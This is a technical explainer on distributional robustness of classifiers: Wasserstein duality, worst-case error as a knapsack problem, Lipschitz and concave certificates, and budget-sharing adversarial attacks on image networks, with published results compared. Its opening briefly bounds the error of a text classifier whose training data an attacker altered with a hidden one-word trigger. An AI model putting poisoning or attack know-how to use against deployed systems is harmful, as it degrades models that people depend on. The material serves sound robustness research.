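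A Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = 0 does not require a distance. If an attacker has altered at most a share α of the labelled documents, a text classifier's error on the clean documents is at most its error on the altered collection plus α. But a hidden trigger makes a distance necessary. If the trigger is a single rare word, the error on documents that contain it is at most α plus the error on the altered collection when an attacker may insert any one word into each document.

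## How is the worst case calculated when the attacker's budget is an average over the data?

When every input has its own limit, finding the worst case takes one separate search around each example. An average budget links these searches, because distance spent on one image is no longer available for the others. A result called strong duality separates them again by putting a price λ on distance. For every finite p and every ε > 0,

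R_p(f, ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + E_P[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − λ c(z, z′)^p ) ] }.

P is the centre of the ball, z is drawn from P, ℓ(z′) is the loss of f on example z′, and c is the label-preserving cost. The formula replaces the search over the whole ball with a search around each data point and a search over a single number, λ.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

Take any λ ≥ 0 and any distribution Q in the ball. Some transport plan γ turns P into Q with an average p-th-power cost of at most ε^p. Its destinations z′ have distribution Q, so we can subtract the cost of transport and add it back:

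R_nat(f, Q) = E_γ[ ℓ(z′) − λ c(z, z′)^p ] + λ E_γ[ c(z, z′)^p ].

The second term is at most λε^p. The first term can only grow if we replace each destination with the one that makes the bracket largest for its origin z. Therefore

R_nat(f, Q) ≤ λε^p + E_P[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − λ c(z, z′)^p ) ].

The right side doesn't depend on Q, so it bounds the risk of every distribution in the ball. (If no plan attains the smallest cost, take one that costs at most δ more and let δ shrink to zero.)

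This inequality, known as weak duality, holds for every λ, so a poor choice of λ makes the bound looser but still valid. However, as with adversarial risk, a search for the inner maximum that misses the largest value may give a number too small to be a bound.

### Why some price makes it exact

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove equality by treating the worst-case risk as a function V(ρ) of the budget ρ = ε^p. V never falls as the budget grows. It is also concave, because an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their risks and requires at most the average of the budgets needed to reach them.

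At any ρ > 0, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it and never goes below it. Let λ be the slope of the line that touches V at ε^p. Then V(ρ′) − λρ′ is largest at ρ′ = ε^p, so

V(ε^p) = λε^p + max over ρ′ of [ V(ρ′) − λρ′ ].

The maximum on the right is what an attacker could achieve with no budget limit but a penalty of λ per unit of cost. This attacker can choose the best move for each data point separately, so the maximum is the average of the inner maxima in the duality formula.

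Choosing separately for each point raises the same measurability question as the map to the worst nearby point did for W_∞. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds for all ε > 0 exactly when exchanging the average and the maximum is valid for every λ > 0. This exchange is always valid for a finite dataset. Their proof also allows infinite costs, which the label-preserving cost requires.

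Earlier proofs of this formula needed stronger assumptions, and some covered only finite samples in a convex space. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) cites a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy that assumes an upper semicontinuous loss and a lower semicontinuous cost. The count of errors is upper semicontinuous if the classifier's scores are continuous and ties count as errors.

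The formula can fail at ε = 0. Suppose the only data point is at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Any positive budget lets the attacker move the point slightly, so the worst-case risk is 1 for every ε > 0. At ε = 0 the worst-case risk is 0, but the formula still gives 1.

### The price of transport

For a given λ, moving an example is worthwhile only if the move raises the loss by more than λ times its transport cost. If λ is too low, the worthwhile moves exceed the budget, and if it is too high, they leave some of the budget unused. At the best λ, the attacker can use exactly the full budget, unless the worst case requires less, in which case λ is 0. Since λ is the slope of V, raising ε^p by a small amount t raises the worst-case risk by about λt.

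The multiplier on the budget constraint must be at least the loss's growth rate, which Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, define as the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the p-th power of the distance. If the multiplier is smaller, an attacker can increase the loss minus the penalty for distance without limit by moving examples ever farther away. If the optimal multiplier equals the growth rate, there may be no worst distribution. For example, suppose the loss is max(0, x − 1), the only data point is at 0, and the order p and the radius are both 1. An attacker who moves a share q of the mass to 1/q uses the whole budget and causes a risk of 1 − q, which approaches 1 as q shrinks but never reaches it.

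When a worst distribution exists for a sample of n points, Gao and Kleywegt show that there is one with at most n + 1 locations. Le and colleagues give a short argument for the case where the list of possible destinations is finite. The attacker chooses how much mass to send from each data point to each destination. The risk and the budget used are both weighted sums of these amounts, so this is a linear programme. It has n + 1 constraints, one to use up the mass of each data point and one for the budget. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with no more positive amounts than constraints. Each of the n points needs at least one destination, so the attacker splits at most one point between two destinations and sends every other point whole to a single destination.

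### Counting errors is a knapsack problem

If the loss counts errors, the only useful move is to the nearest error. Let m(z) be the distance from z to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, with m(z) = 0 if it already gets z wrong. Moving z there raises the loss to 1 and costs λm(z)^p, so the inner maximum is max(0, 1 − λm(z)^p), and the worst-case error rate is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + E_P[ max(0, 1 − λm(z)^p) ] }.

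*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that, for a finite sample, calculating the worst case is a fractional knapsack problem. In a knapsack problem, one packs the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, and in the fractional version one may cut an item. Here, examples with equal weight in the dataset have equal value, and m(z)^p is what counts against the limit. The best strategy is greedy. It takes the examples in order of their distance from an error, nearest first, until the budget runs out, and splits the last one if necessary.

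Suppose a dataset has ten equally weighted examples, and the classifier gets one of them wrong. Four others are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away from the nearest point it gets wrong, and the remaining five are at least 0.8 away. The radius ε is 0.1.

| Order | Allowance | New errors the attacker can cause | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distances add up to at most 1 | the examples at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 50% |
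| 2 | squared distances add up to at most 0.1 | the examples at 0.1 and 0.2, and 5/9 of the one at 0.3 | 35.6% |
| ∞ | at most 0.1 for each example | the example at 0.1 | 20% |

Under order 2, moving the first two examples uses 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 of the allowance. The remaining 0.05 pays for 5/9 of the next move, which costs 0.09. The best price is λ = 1/0.09, or about 11.1, at which moving the example at 0.3 costs exactly as much as it gains. That is why the attacker can split it. Putting this price in the formula gives

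11.1 × 0.01 + (1 + 0.889 + 0.556) / 10 = 0.356,

the same answer as the greedy method. A price of 5 or 20 gives a bound of 40%, which is valid but looser. The price also predicts the effect of a slightly larger budget. If ε² rises from 0.01 to 0.011, the worst-case error rate rises by 0.001 × 11.1, or 1.1 percentage points.

One can also reverse the calculation to find the budget the attacker needs to reach a given error rate. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that under order 1 the worst-case error rate is at most a share s exactly when s times the average distance to an error, taken over the closest share s of the examples, is at least ε. In the example, the closest half of the data is 0.2 from an error on average, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a radius of 0.1 is just enough for a 50% error rate. In finance, an average over the worst share of outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk.

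For a very small radius, the attacker's budget is too small to move all of the probability mass of even the correct example closest to an error. The worst-case error rate under order 1 is then the natural error rate plus ε divided by that example's distance from an error. With ε = 0.005, it is 10% + 0.005/0.1 = 15%. A learner who minimises this quantity will choose a classifier with the fewest errors and, among those, the one with the largest such distance. Minimising adversarial risk doesn't have this effect, because if the classes are separable, every classifier that keeps all examples more than ε from an error has an adversarial risk of 0.

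For a linear classifier, the distance to an error is the score for the correct label divided by the size of the weights. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this formula to turn training against the worst case into an ordinary minimisation. The objective is a "ramp" loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. It isn't convex, but in their tests standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum. Mislabelled points also did less harm than with the hinge loss, a common alternative, because each example adds at most 1 to the ramp loss, while the hinge loss has no upper limit.

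For a neural network, allocating the budget is just as easy once the distances to the nearest errors are known, but those distances are hard to find. An attack may find an error that isn't the nearest one and so overestimate the distance, in which case the greedy calculation gives a worst-case error rate that is too low. Le and colleagues use attacks this way to get lower bounds, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

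### Fixing the price instead of the radius

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain an upper bound by replacing the count of errors with a smooth loss and choosing λ in advance. For each training example z, they use gradient ascent to look for the z′ that maximises ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)², then adjust the network to lower its loss at z′. The penalty λc(z, z′)² keeps z′ from moving far from z, although there is no fixed limit on the distance.

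Gradient ascent may stop at a peak that is not the highest, but a large enough λ prevents this. Suppose that c is the Euclidean distance between inputs with the same label, and that the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the loss then has a second derivative of at most L, while λc² has a second derivative of 2λ. The function being maximised, the loss minus λc², therefore has a second derivative of at most L − 2λ. When λ > L/2, this bound is negative, so the function is strongly concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly.

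After the search, the learner can read off a certificate, a computed number guaranteed to be at least as large as the worst-case risk. For any radius ε it is

λε² + the average of the inner maxima.

The certificate is exact at one radius, ε̂, the square root of the average squared distance that the examples moved. At that radius, the term λε̂² cancels the transport penalty, so the bound equals the average loss on the moved examples. Those examples form a distribution within ε̂ of the original, so they attain the bound.

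This radius, ε̂, is less than G/L if the slope of the loss never exceeds G and λ is above L/2. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals 2λ(x′ − x), so each example moves a distance equal to the slope divided by 2λ, which is less than G/L. With G = 5 and L = 50, for instance, ε̂ must be below 0.1.

The certificate remains valid at larger radii but becomes looser, because it grows linearly in ε² while the true worst-case risk is concave in ε². In the same example, λ is at least 25, so increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 adds at least 25 × (0.09 − 0.01) = 2 to the bound. That is too much for cross-entropy loss, where a bound above 0.69 guarantees nothing about the error rate. A lower λ would make the certificate exact at a larger radius, but once λ falls below L/2, gradient ascent may miss the global maximum, and the computed number is no longer guaranteed to be a bound.

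The method also doesn't apply to most networks, because they use ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, input), so its gradient jumps at 0 and no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. They recommend smoother units, such as exponential linear units (ELUs).

### A smooth loss can rank classifiers wrongly

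The worst-case cross-entropy can be lower for a classifier that makes more errors. Suppose all the data have the same label and lie in several clusters, so far apart that the attacker can move only a negligible share of the data between them. Classifier A gives the correct label a lead of 0.01 over the other label everywhere. Classifier B gives a tie in and around the clusters that hold 90% of the data, and gives the correct label a very large lead around the rest. Even under attack, A makes no errors, and its cross-entropy is 0.688. B gets at least 90% of the data wrong, since ties count as errors, but its worst-case cross-entropy is only about 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624.

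Le and colleagues prove that this can happen at every positive radius and every order, for cross-entropy and several other common losses. The only losses that always rank classifiers by their worst-case error rate are positive multiples of the error count, with or without a fixed amount added for each label. Gradient ascent doesn't work on any of these. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose estimated worst cases rank in opposite orders under the two losses. A cross-entropy certificate is still valid, but it is unreliable for choosing between networks.

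### The 2017 experiments

Sinha and colleagues first tried their method on points in a plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. About 70% of the points were inside, so the best protection was to push the boundary outwards. With λ = 2 and ELUs, their method enlarged the boundary evenly, but with ReLUs the boundary was lopsided. The certificate almost equalled the estimated worst-case loss when the attacker's budget was near ε̂ and was looser at other budgets.

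They then trained a small ELU network on MNIST. Like the networks they trained with other methods, it was at least 99% accurate on clean test images. It withstood small perturbations better than the other networks did, but did worse against large ones. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

Even in this favourable setting, the guarantee was incomplete. The inner problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images, so the search could have missed the maximum on the other 2%. The plots of the certificate also omit the term for sampling error, and Sinha and colleagues concede that bounds that include it may be too large for security-critical uses.

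### Letting the price adjust

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, got similar MNIST results with the original small network but found the method much less effective on larger networks. The table compares the method with standard adversarial training and with their own method. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack.

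| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, fixed price | 91.8 / 4.5 | 83.7 / 39.8 | 56.6 / 21.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 99.4 / 88.9 | 86.4 / 42.5 | 72.4 / 39.3 |
| Bui and colleagues, learned price | 99.5 / 90.0 | 86.4 / 44.8 | 73.5 / 41.9 |

The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage because the attacks could change every pixel by a fixed amount, up to 0.3 on MNIST, whereas Sinha and colleagues designed their method for small changes in Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, reducing the penalty λ from 5 to 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 13.7% to 45.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 71.6%. The best robustness therefore came from a low penalty, where the theory provides the least support.

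Bui and colleagues adjust λ during training instead of fixing it. After each batch of images, they lower λ if the average cost of the perturbations was below the budget and raise it if the cost was above. This is gradient descent on λ in the duality formula. They also show that standard adversarial training is a special case. If the cost of a perturbation equals its distance up to ε and is infinite beyond that, every perturbation with finite cost has a cost of at most ε. An average budget of ε then imposes no further limit, the optimal λ is 0, and the formula reduces to adversarial risk. In practice, they replace the infinite cost with a steep but finite one, so an image can move slightly beyond ε if doing so raises the loss enough.

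The improvements in the table were measured on only 1,000 test images per dataset, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. With a larger network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the learned penalty raised the accuracy of three existing methods by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The largest gains were on MNIST, against perturbations bigger than those used in training. For one method trained with a budget of 0.3, the learned penalty raised accuracy against perturbations of 0.4 from 0.6% to 94.5%. But Bui and colleagues measured this with projected gradient descent alone, which can miss errors.

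It isn't clear that sharing a budget between images explains the gains. Bui and colleagues report that λ drifted to 0 whatever its starting value, because the average perturbation was usually below the budget. With λ at 0, an attacker who searched thoroughly would move images much farther, so the short search presumably limited the perturbations. A slightly larger radius doesn't fully explain the gains either. By the end of training, the largest pixel change averaged 0.034 instead of 0.031. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 0.034 improved accuracy by 0.75 points on average over a range of attack strengths, compared with 3.08 points for the method that learned λ.

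Bai and colleagues avoid the search for λ by calculating how fast the worst-case risk starts to rise as the radius grows from zero. They use this rate to approximate the worst-case risk for small radii, and derive attacks and a training method from the approximation. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) continues this work.

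## Which upper bounds can be computed for a neural network?

Computing the worst-case risk exactly with the duality formula requires finding the highest penalised loss around every data point, and for a large network nobody can be sure of having found it. Other bounds avoid this search by using a limit on how much the loss can rise when an input moves a given distance.

The simplest of these uses one number, the Lipschitz constant L of the loss. It is the smallest number for which

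|ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)| ≤ L c(z, z′) for all z and z′,

so it is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. (In Sinha and colleagues' certificate, L limited how fast the slope changes, not the slope itself.) Take any distribution Q in the ball of order p and radius ε around P, and a plan γ that turns P into Q within the budget. Then

R_nat(f, Q) − R_nat(f, P) = E_γ[ ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) ] ≤ L E_γ[ c(z, z′) ] ≤ L ( E_γ[ c(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p) ≤ Lε.

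The second inequality holds because W_p never falls as p rises, which is also true of the averages for a single plan. Since Q was arbitrary,

R_p(f, ε) ≤ R_nat(f, P) + Lε

for every order p. In practice P is a finite dataset, and R_nat(f, P) is the average loss on it, the empirical risk.

The bound is useful only if Lε is small. For example, with L = 100, a cross-entropy bound can stay below the useful limit of 0.69 only if the radius ε is under 0.007. The bound doesn't work for the count of errors, because that loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite L.

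### When the Lipschitz bound is exact

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that the bound is exact for linear classifiers at order 1 when the loss is steepest far from the data. This holds for cross-entropy with two labels, whose slope approaches 1 as the classifier's score moves further toward the wrong label. L is then the dual norm ‖β‖\_\* of the weight vector β, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance.

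An attacker can move a share q of the data by ε/q in the direction that lowers the correct score fastest. For small q, this raises the risk by almost ‖β‖\_\* ε. If ‖β‖\_\* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case risk is exactly 0.2 above the empirical risk. Training a linear classifier against the worst distribution is therefore the same as ordinary training with regularisation, a penalty on the size of its weights.

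The attack must be able to move a few points very far, so if pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the true worst case can be lower than the bound. According to *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), for Wasserstein distances of order above 1, the worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk plus a Lipschitz penalty only if the loss is linear or an absolute value. For other losses at these orders, the Lipschitz bound is still valid but not exact.

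### Why the constant explodes in deep networks

A deep network applies its layers one after another, so multiplying their Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the whole network's constant. For a weight matrix and Euclidean distance, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warns that it can be far too high.

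Suppose one layer stretches horizontal changes by a factor of 10 and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of their Lipschitz constants is 100, but together the two layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant for the pair is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

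*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates the effect of this misalignment. If the directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction much more than all others, the product is too high by a factor of at least about π for each activation layer. For five weight matrices with four activation layers between them, these factors multiply to about 100. Scaman and Virmaux also trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, so a grid search finds nearly the exact Lipschitz constant.

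| Layers | Product of layer constants | Scaman and Virmaux's improved bound | Constant found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Scaman and Virmaux's improved bound treats neighbouring layers in pairs, which removes some of the overestimate caused by misalignment between layers. At ten layers it is still more than 100 times too high. A grid search is impossible for images, and Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers. For AlexNet, an early image network, the product of the layers' constants is about 36 million, and the improved method gives about 5.5 million. Nobody knows how far either bound is from the true constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the steepest gradient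 in a sample of inputs gives a lower bound on the constant.

Overestimating the Lipschitz constants of the activations makes the product bound looser. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid function, when the exact value is 1/4. Over ten sigmoid layers, this error alone multiplies the bound by about a million.

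Limiting the norms of the weight matrices during training can also keep the Lipschitz constant small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for a small CIFAR-10 network in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Its Lipschitz bound was 15.2, compared with 7,619 for an ordinarily trained network with the same accuracy of about 45%. It also lost less accuracy under adversarial attack.

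The same approach was much less successful on a language model with 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10^264. On the batch of text they examined, no internal value of that model exceeded 160, so it was far from the worst case the bound allows.

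If each input can move at most ε, only the slopes within ε of the data matter, so a local Lipschitz constant is enough. When the limit applies only to the average distance moved, the attacker can move a few points much farther than ε, and a local constant no longer gives a guarantee.

### The gradient estimate

Slopes at the data points themselves are easy to calculate. Let g(z) be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It is the fastest rate at which the loss rises as the input starts to move away from z. If Δ is Euclidean distance, g(z) is the length of the gradient, and if Δ is the largest pixel change, g(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The estimate is

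R_p(f, ε) ≈ R_nat(f, P) + ε ( E_P[ g(z)^q ] )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

To derive the formula above, suppose the attacker moves each example z a short distance d(z). The loss on that example rises by about g(z)d(z), so the attacker maximizes the average of g(z)d(z) while keeping the average of d(z)^p at most ε^p. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then gives the formula.

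If two examples have slopes of 1 and 7, the multiplier of ε is 4 for order ∞ (the average) and 5 for order 2 (the root mean square). The multiplier approaches 7, the largest slope, as the order p falls towards 1. At order 2 with ε = 0.01, the attacker moves the first example by 0.002 and the second by 0.014.

Bai and colleagues state that, for orders above 1 and a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, the error of this estimate shrinks faster than ε. At order 1 this can fail no matter how small ε is, because an attacker can move a tiny share of the data to a distant point where the loss is steeper than at any data point.

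The estimate isn't an upper bound, because the slope can change as soon as the input moves. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 at a single data point, and moving the input lowers the lead by 100 per unit of distance. The cross-entropy there is 0.00005 and its slope is 0.0045, so with ε = 0.2 and order ∞, the estimate is about 0.001. But the attacker can turn the lead into a deficit of 10, which raises the loss to 10. The Lipschitz bound, with L = 100, is 20. The estimate can therefore be far too low for a confident classifier, whose loss is almost flat at the data even when errors are nearby.

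Gao and colleagues turn the estimate into an upper bound by adding a term for curvature. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, adding Hε² is enough for Wasserstein distances of order 2 or more. In the example, H is 2,500, so the corrected bound is about 100, five times the Lipschitz bound. Neither this correction nor Sinha and colleagues' certificate is available for ReLU networks.

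### The concave certificate

Chu replaces the single slope L with a curve that shows how much the loss can rise within each distance. The growth rate around an example z is

Δ(z, t) = max ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) over all z′ with c(z, z′) ≤ t.

This growth rate is a function of the distance t, whereas Gao and Kleywegt's was a single number. Let Δ_max(t) be the largest growth rate at distance t over all examples in the dataset. Δ_max may have jumps and flat stretches, so Chu bounds it from above by its least concave majorant C, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. C is shaped like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

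Concavity allows the use of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. For order 1 and any plan γ within the budget,

E_γ[ ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) ] ≤ E_γ[ C(c(z, z′)) ] ≤ C( E_γ[ c(z, z′) ] ) ≤ C(ε).

The worst-case risk is therefore at most R_nat(f, P) + C(ε). For other finite orders p, we take the majorant of Δ_max as a function of t^p instead of t and evaluate it at ε^p. For order ∞, Chu uses the bound with a slightly enlarged radius instead of a majorant.

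The certificate is never worse than the Lipschitz bound, because the straight line Lt is itself a concave curve above Δ_max. It can be much better. Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 1 and has L = 10. With ε = 0.5, the Lipschitz bound adds 5 to the empirical risk, while the concave certificate adds at most 1 because the growth rate never exceeds 1. Even this doesn't help a defender, since the risk can't exceed 1 anyway. The certificate is informative only when the curve at ε is well below the maximum loss.

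Chu also proves a lower bound, by describing an attack that gives every example the same budget. For each example, the attacker chooses a distance t of at least ε and moves a share (ε/t)^p of its mass that far. This uses exactly the permitted budget, so

R_p(f, ε) ≥ R_nat(f, P) + average over the examples of max (ε/t)^p Δ(z, t) over all t ≥ ε.

The two bounds coincide if every example has the same growth rate and it is concave when plotted against t^p. Otherwise there can be a large gap, as the ten examples from the knapsack calculation illustrate. One is already wrong, four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from an error, and we now put the other five at exactly 0.8. For order 1, the error rates are:

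| Radius | Lower bound | True worst case | Concave certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.4% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 50% | 110% |

At the small radius the certificate is exact, because the best attack perturbs only the example closest to an error. At the larger radius it exceeds 100%, because Δ_max is calculated as if every example in the dataset were 0.1 from an error, which is the distance for the most vulnerable example.

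### When the worst-case risk is finite

We have seen that an attacker of order 1 can raise the average squared error of a linear model without limit. Chu's two bounds give the general rule. Take a linear model that predicts a number y as ⟨x, θ⟩, the sum of the inputs weighted by θ, and let the loss be |y − ⟨x, θ⟩|^α. The weights θ are not all zero, the inputs are unbounded and the labels stay fixed. Moving an input by t can raise the loss by about (‖θ‖\_\* t)^α when t is large. The attack behind the lower bound moves a share (ε/t)^p of the mass that far, so it adds about

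ε^p ‖θ‖\_\*^α t^(α − p)

to the risk. If α > p, this grows without limit as t increases, and the worst-case risk is infinite for every ε > 0. If p ≥ α, the growth rate plotted against t^p lies below a finite concave curve, so the certificate is finite. For finite p, the worst-case risk is therefore finite exactly when p ≥ α.

Absolute error (α = 1), for example, has a finite worst case at every order. With cubed error, order 2, ε = 0.1, ‖θ‖\_\* = 1 and a model that fits the data perfectly, an attacker can raise the average loss by 1 by moving one millionth of the data, or by 100 by moving one ten-billionth of the data farther. This cannot happen with images whose pixel values are bounded, because the growth rate of a continuous loss stops rising once t reaches the largest possible distance between two images.

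Losses with α below 1, such as the square root of the error (α = 1/2), are infinitely steep at zero error, so they have no Lipschitz bound, and their gradient doesn't exist at a perfectly fitted example. The concave certificate still applies and adds at most (‖θ‖\_\* ε)^α. For the square root, with ‖θ‖\_\* = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1.

### Working through a network layer by layer

Nobody can calculate the growth rate of a large network exactly, because that again requires finding the worst nearby input. Chu instead uses a looser curve, the "adversarial score". A layer's score is a concave, non-decreasing function F(t) that limits how far the layer's output can move when its input moves by t from any starting point. When layer 2 follows layer 1, their combined score is F₂(F₁(t)). The score of the whole network with its loss, evaluated at ε, is at least C(ε) for order 1, so it gives a valid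 bound for every order.

For a weight matrix, F(t) is the spectral norm times t, as in the Lipschitz bound. The gain comes from layers whose output can't grow indefinitely. Tanh, an activation function whose values lie between −1 and 1, is one of these. For a layer of n tanh units and Euclidean distance,

F(t) = 2√n tanh( t / (2√n) ),

which is close to t for small t but never exceeds 2√n. Consider a network with four weight matrices of spectral norm 10 and a layer of 16 tanh units after each of the first three. The limits on the change in its output are:

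| Input moved by | Lipschitz bound | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 80.0 |

The score offers almost no improvement for the smallest movement. For the largest, the last tanh layer stops the inflation that the earlier layers built up. Wider layers have a higher upper limit, so the improvement starts at larger movements.

LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, benefits in the same way. Its rescaling step divides the vector of values x by √(‖x‖²/n + c), where n is the number of values and the small constant c prevents division by zero. The Lipschitz constant of this step is 1/√c, or about 316 for the common choice c = 0.00001. But the output has a length below √n, so with n = 100 no perturbation can move it by more than 20.

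Attention, the operation a transformer uses to weigh the parts of its input against each other, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form, because it multiplies inputs together. But Chu shows that if the norm of the input matrix is at most b, changing the input by t changes the attention scores by at most 2b‖W‖t + ‖W‖t², where W is a weight matrix. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which limits the effect further.

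Chu's formula for softmax is too low to be an upper bound for small changes, because its slope at zero is 1/4 and Luo and colleagues prove that the exact Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2. For a single set of weights, a safe replacement is the smaller of t/2 and √2, where √2 is the greatest possible distance between two sets of weights.

For a plain ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy, the score equals the Lipschitz bound, so the layer-by-layer method gives no improvement over that bound, however deep the network is.

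### Travel times in Madrid

Chu compared the Lipschitz bound, the gradient estimate and the adversarial score on a regression problem, predicting the travel time to the centre of Madrid from a location's coordinates. The data were 1,000 random points from the city's road network, each with its shortest travel time. The network had two layers of 16 tanh units, and the loss was the absolute error. Chu tracked all three quantities during training at ε = 0.001, then varied ε from 0 to 0.001 for the networks with the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss.

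The score, the Lipschitz bound and the gradient estimate all rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive as it fitted the data better. The score was well below the Lipschitz bound during training, and below it at every budget. It also fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. The gradient estimate can be above or below the true worst case, so it has no fixed place in the order.

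The score and the gradient estimate are not fully comparable, because Chu let the travel times change as well as the coordinates. The score includes both kinds of change, but the gradient estimate covers only the coordinates. Each unit of time counts as 0.0001 towards the budget, so a budget of 0.001 allows an average change of 10 units. Chu also didn't compare the bounds with the damage done by an actual attack, so the experiment ranks the bounds but doesn't show how loose they are. The network is tiny, with two inputs and a few hundred parameters, whereas the ResNet-18 used in the poisoning experiments has about 11 million.

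## How close do the bounds come to the damage that attacks achieve?

The error rate under any attack that stays inside the ball is a lower bound on a network's worst-case error rate, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack causes a 40% error rate and a certificate guarantees at most 60%, the worst case lies between the two, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether the attack is too weak or the certificate too loose.

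Researchers usually report accuracy instead of error, which swaps the upper and lower bounds. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might lower accuracy further.

This gap is different from the slack in the poisoning theorem, which separates the worst case from the risk on the clean data.

### Dividing a budget among images

At a finite order, an attacker has to divide the budget among the images. Bai and colleagues built an attack that does this because, they say, earlier papers on training against a shared budget had tested their networks only with attacks on single images. At each step, the attack moves the images along their gradients, farther where the loss is steeper, then rescales all the perturbations by the same factor so that together they use exactly the budget.

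The attack's effectiveness depends heavily on the loss it tries to raise. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for each image, AutoAttack reduced the average accuracy of leading robust networks to 57.66%. Worst-case accuracy at order 2 and the same radius can't be higher than that, but the new attack reduced accuracy only to 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with another common loss, the difference of logits ratio. Both versions wasted budget on images that the networks already misclassified. Bai and colleagues then made the second loss constant on misclassified images, so that the attack doesn't perturb them, and accuracy dropped to 45.46%.

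Even the improved attack causes less damage than is possible. Bai and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. It succeeded on every photograph, with changes whose root mean square was 0.000711. An attacker of order 2 with that budget can therefore cause 1,000 errors, but the shared-budget attack caused 934.

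Le and colleagues first search for the nearest error to each correctly classified image. They pick the few wrong labels with the highest scores and move towards each in steps of ε/4, for at most 16 steps. When the network first makes an error, they repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one, and keep the closest error. They then use a linear programme to choose how much of each image's mass to move. This is the knapsack calculation again, with estimated distances in place of exact ones.

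The table shows the lowest accuracy, in percent, that any of their attacks reached on one ResNet-18 per dataset. The radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | Order ∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 25.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

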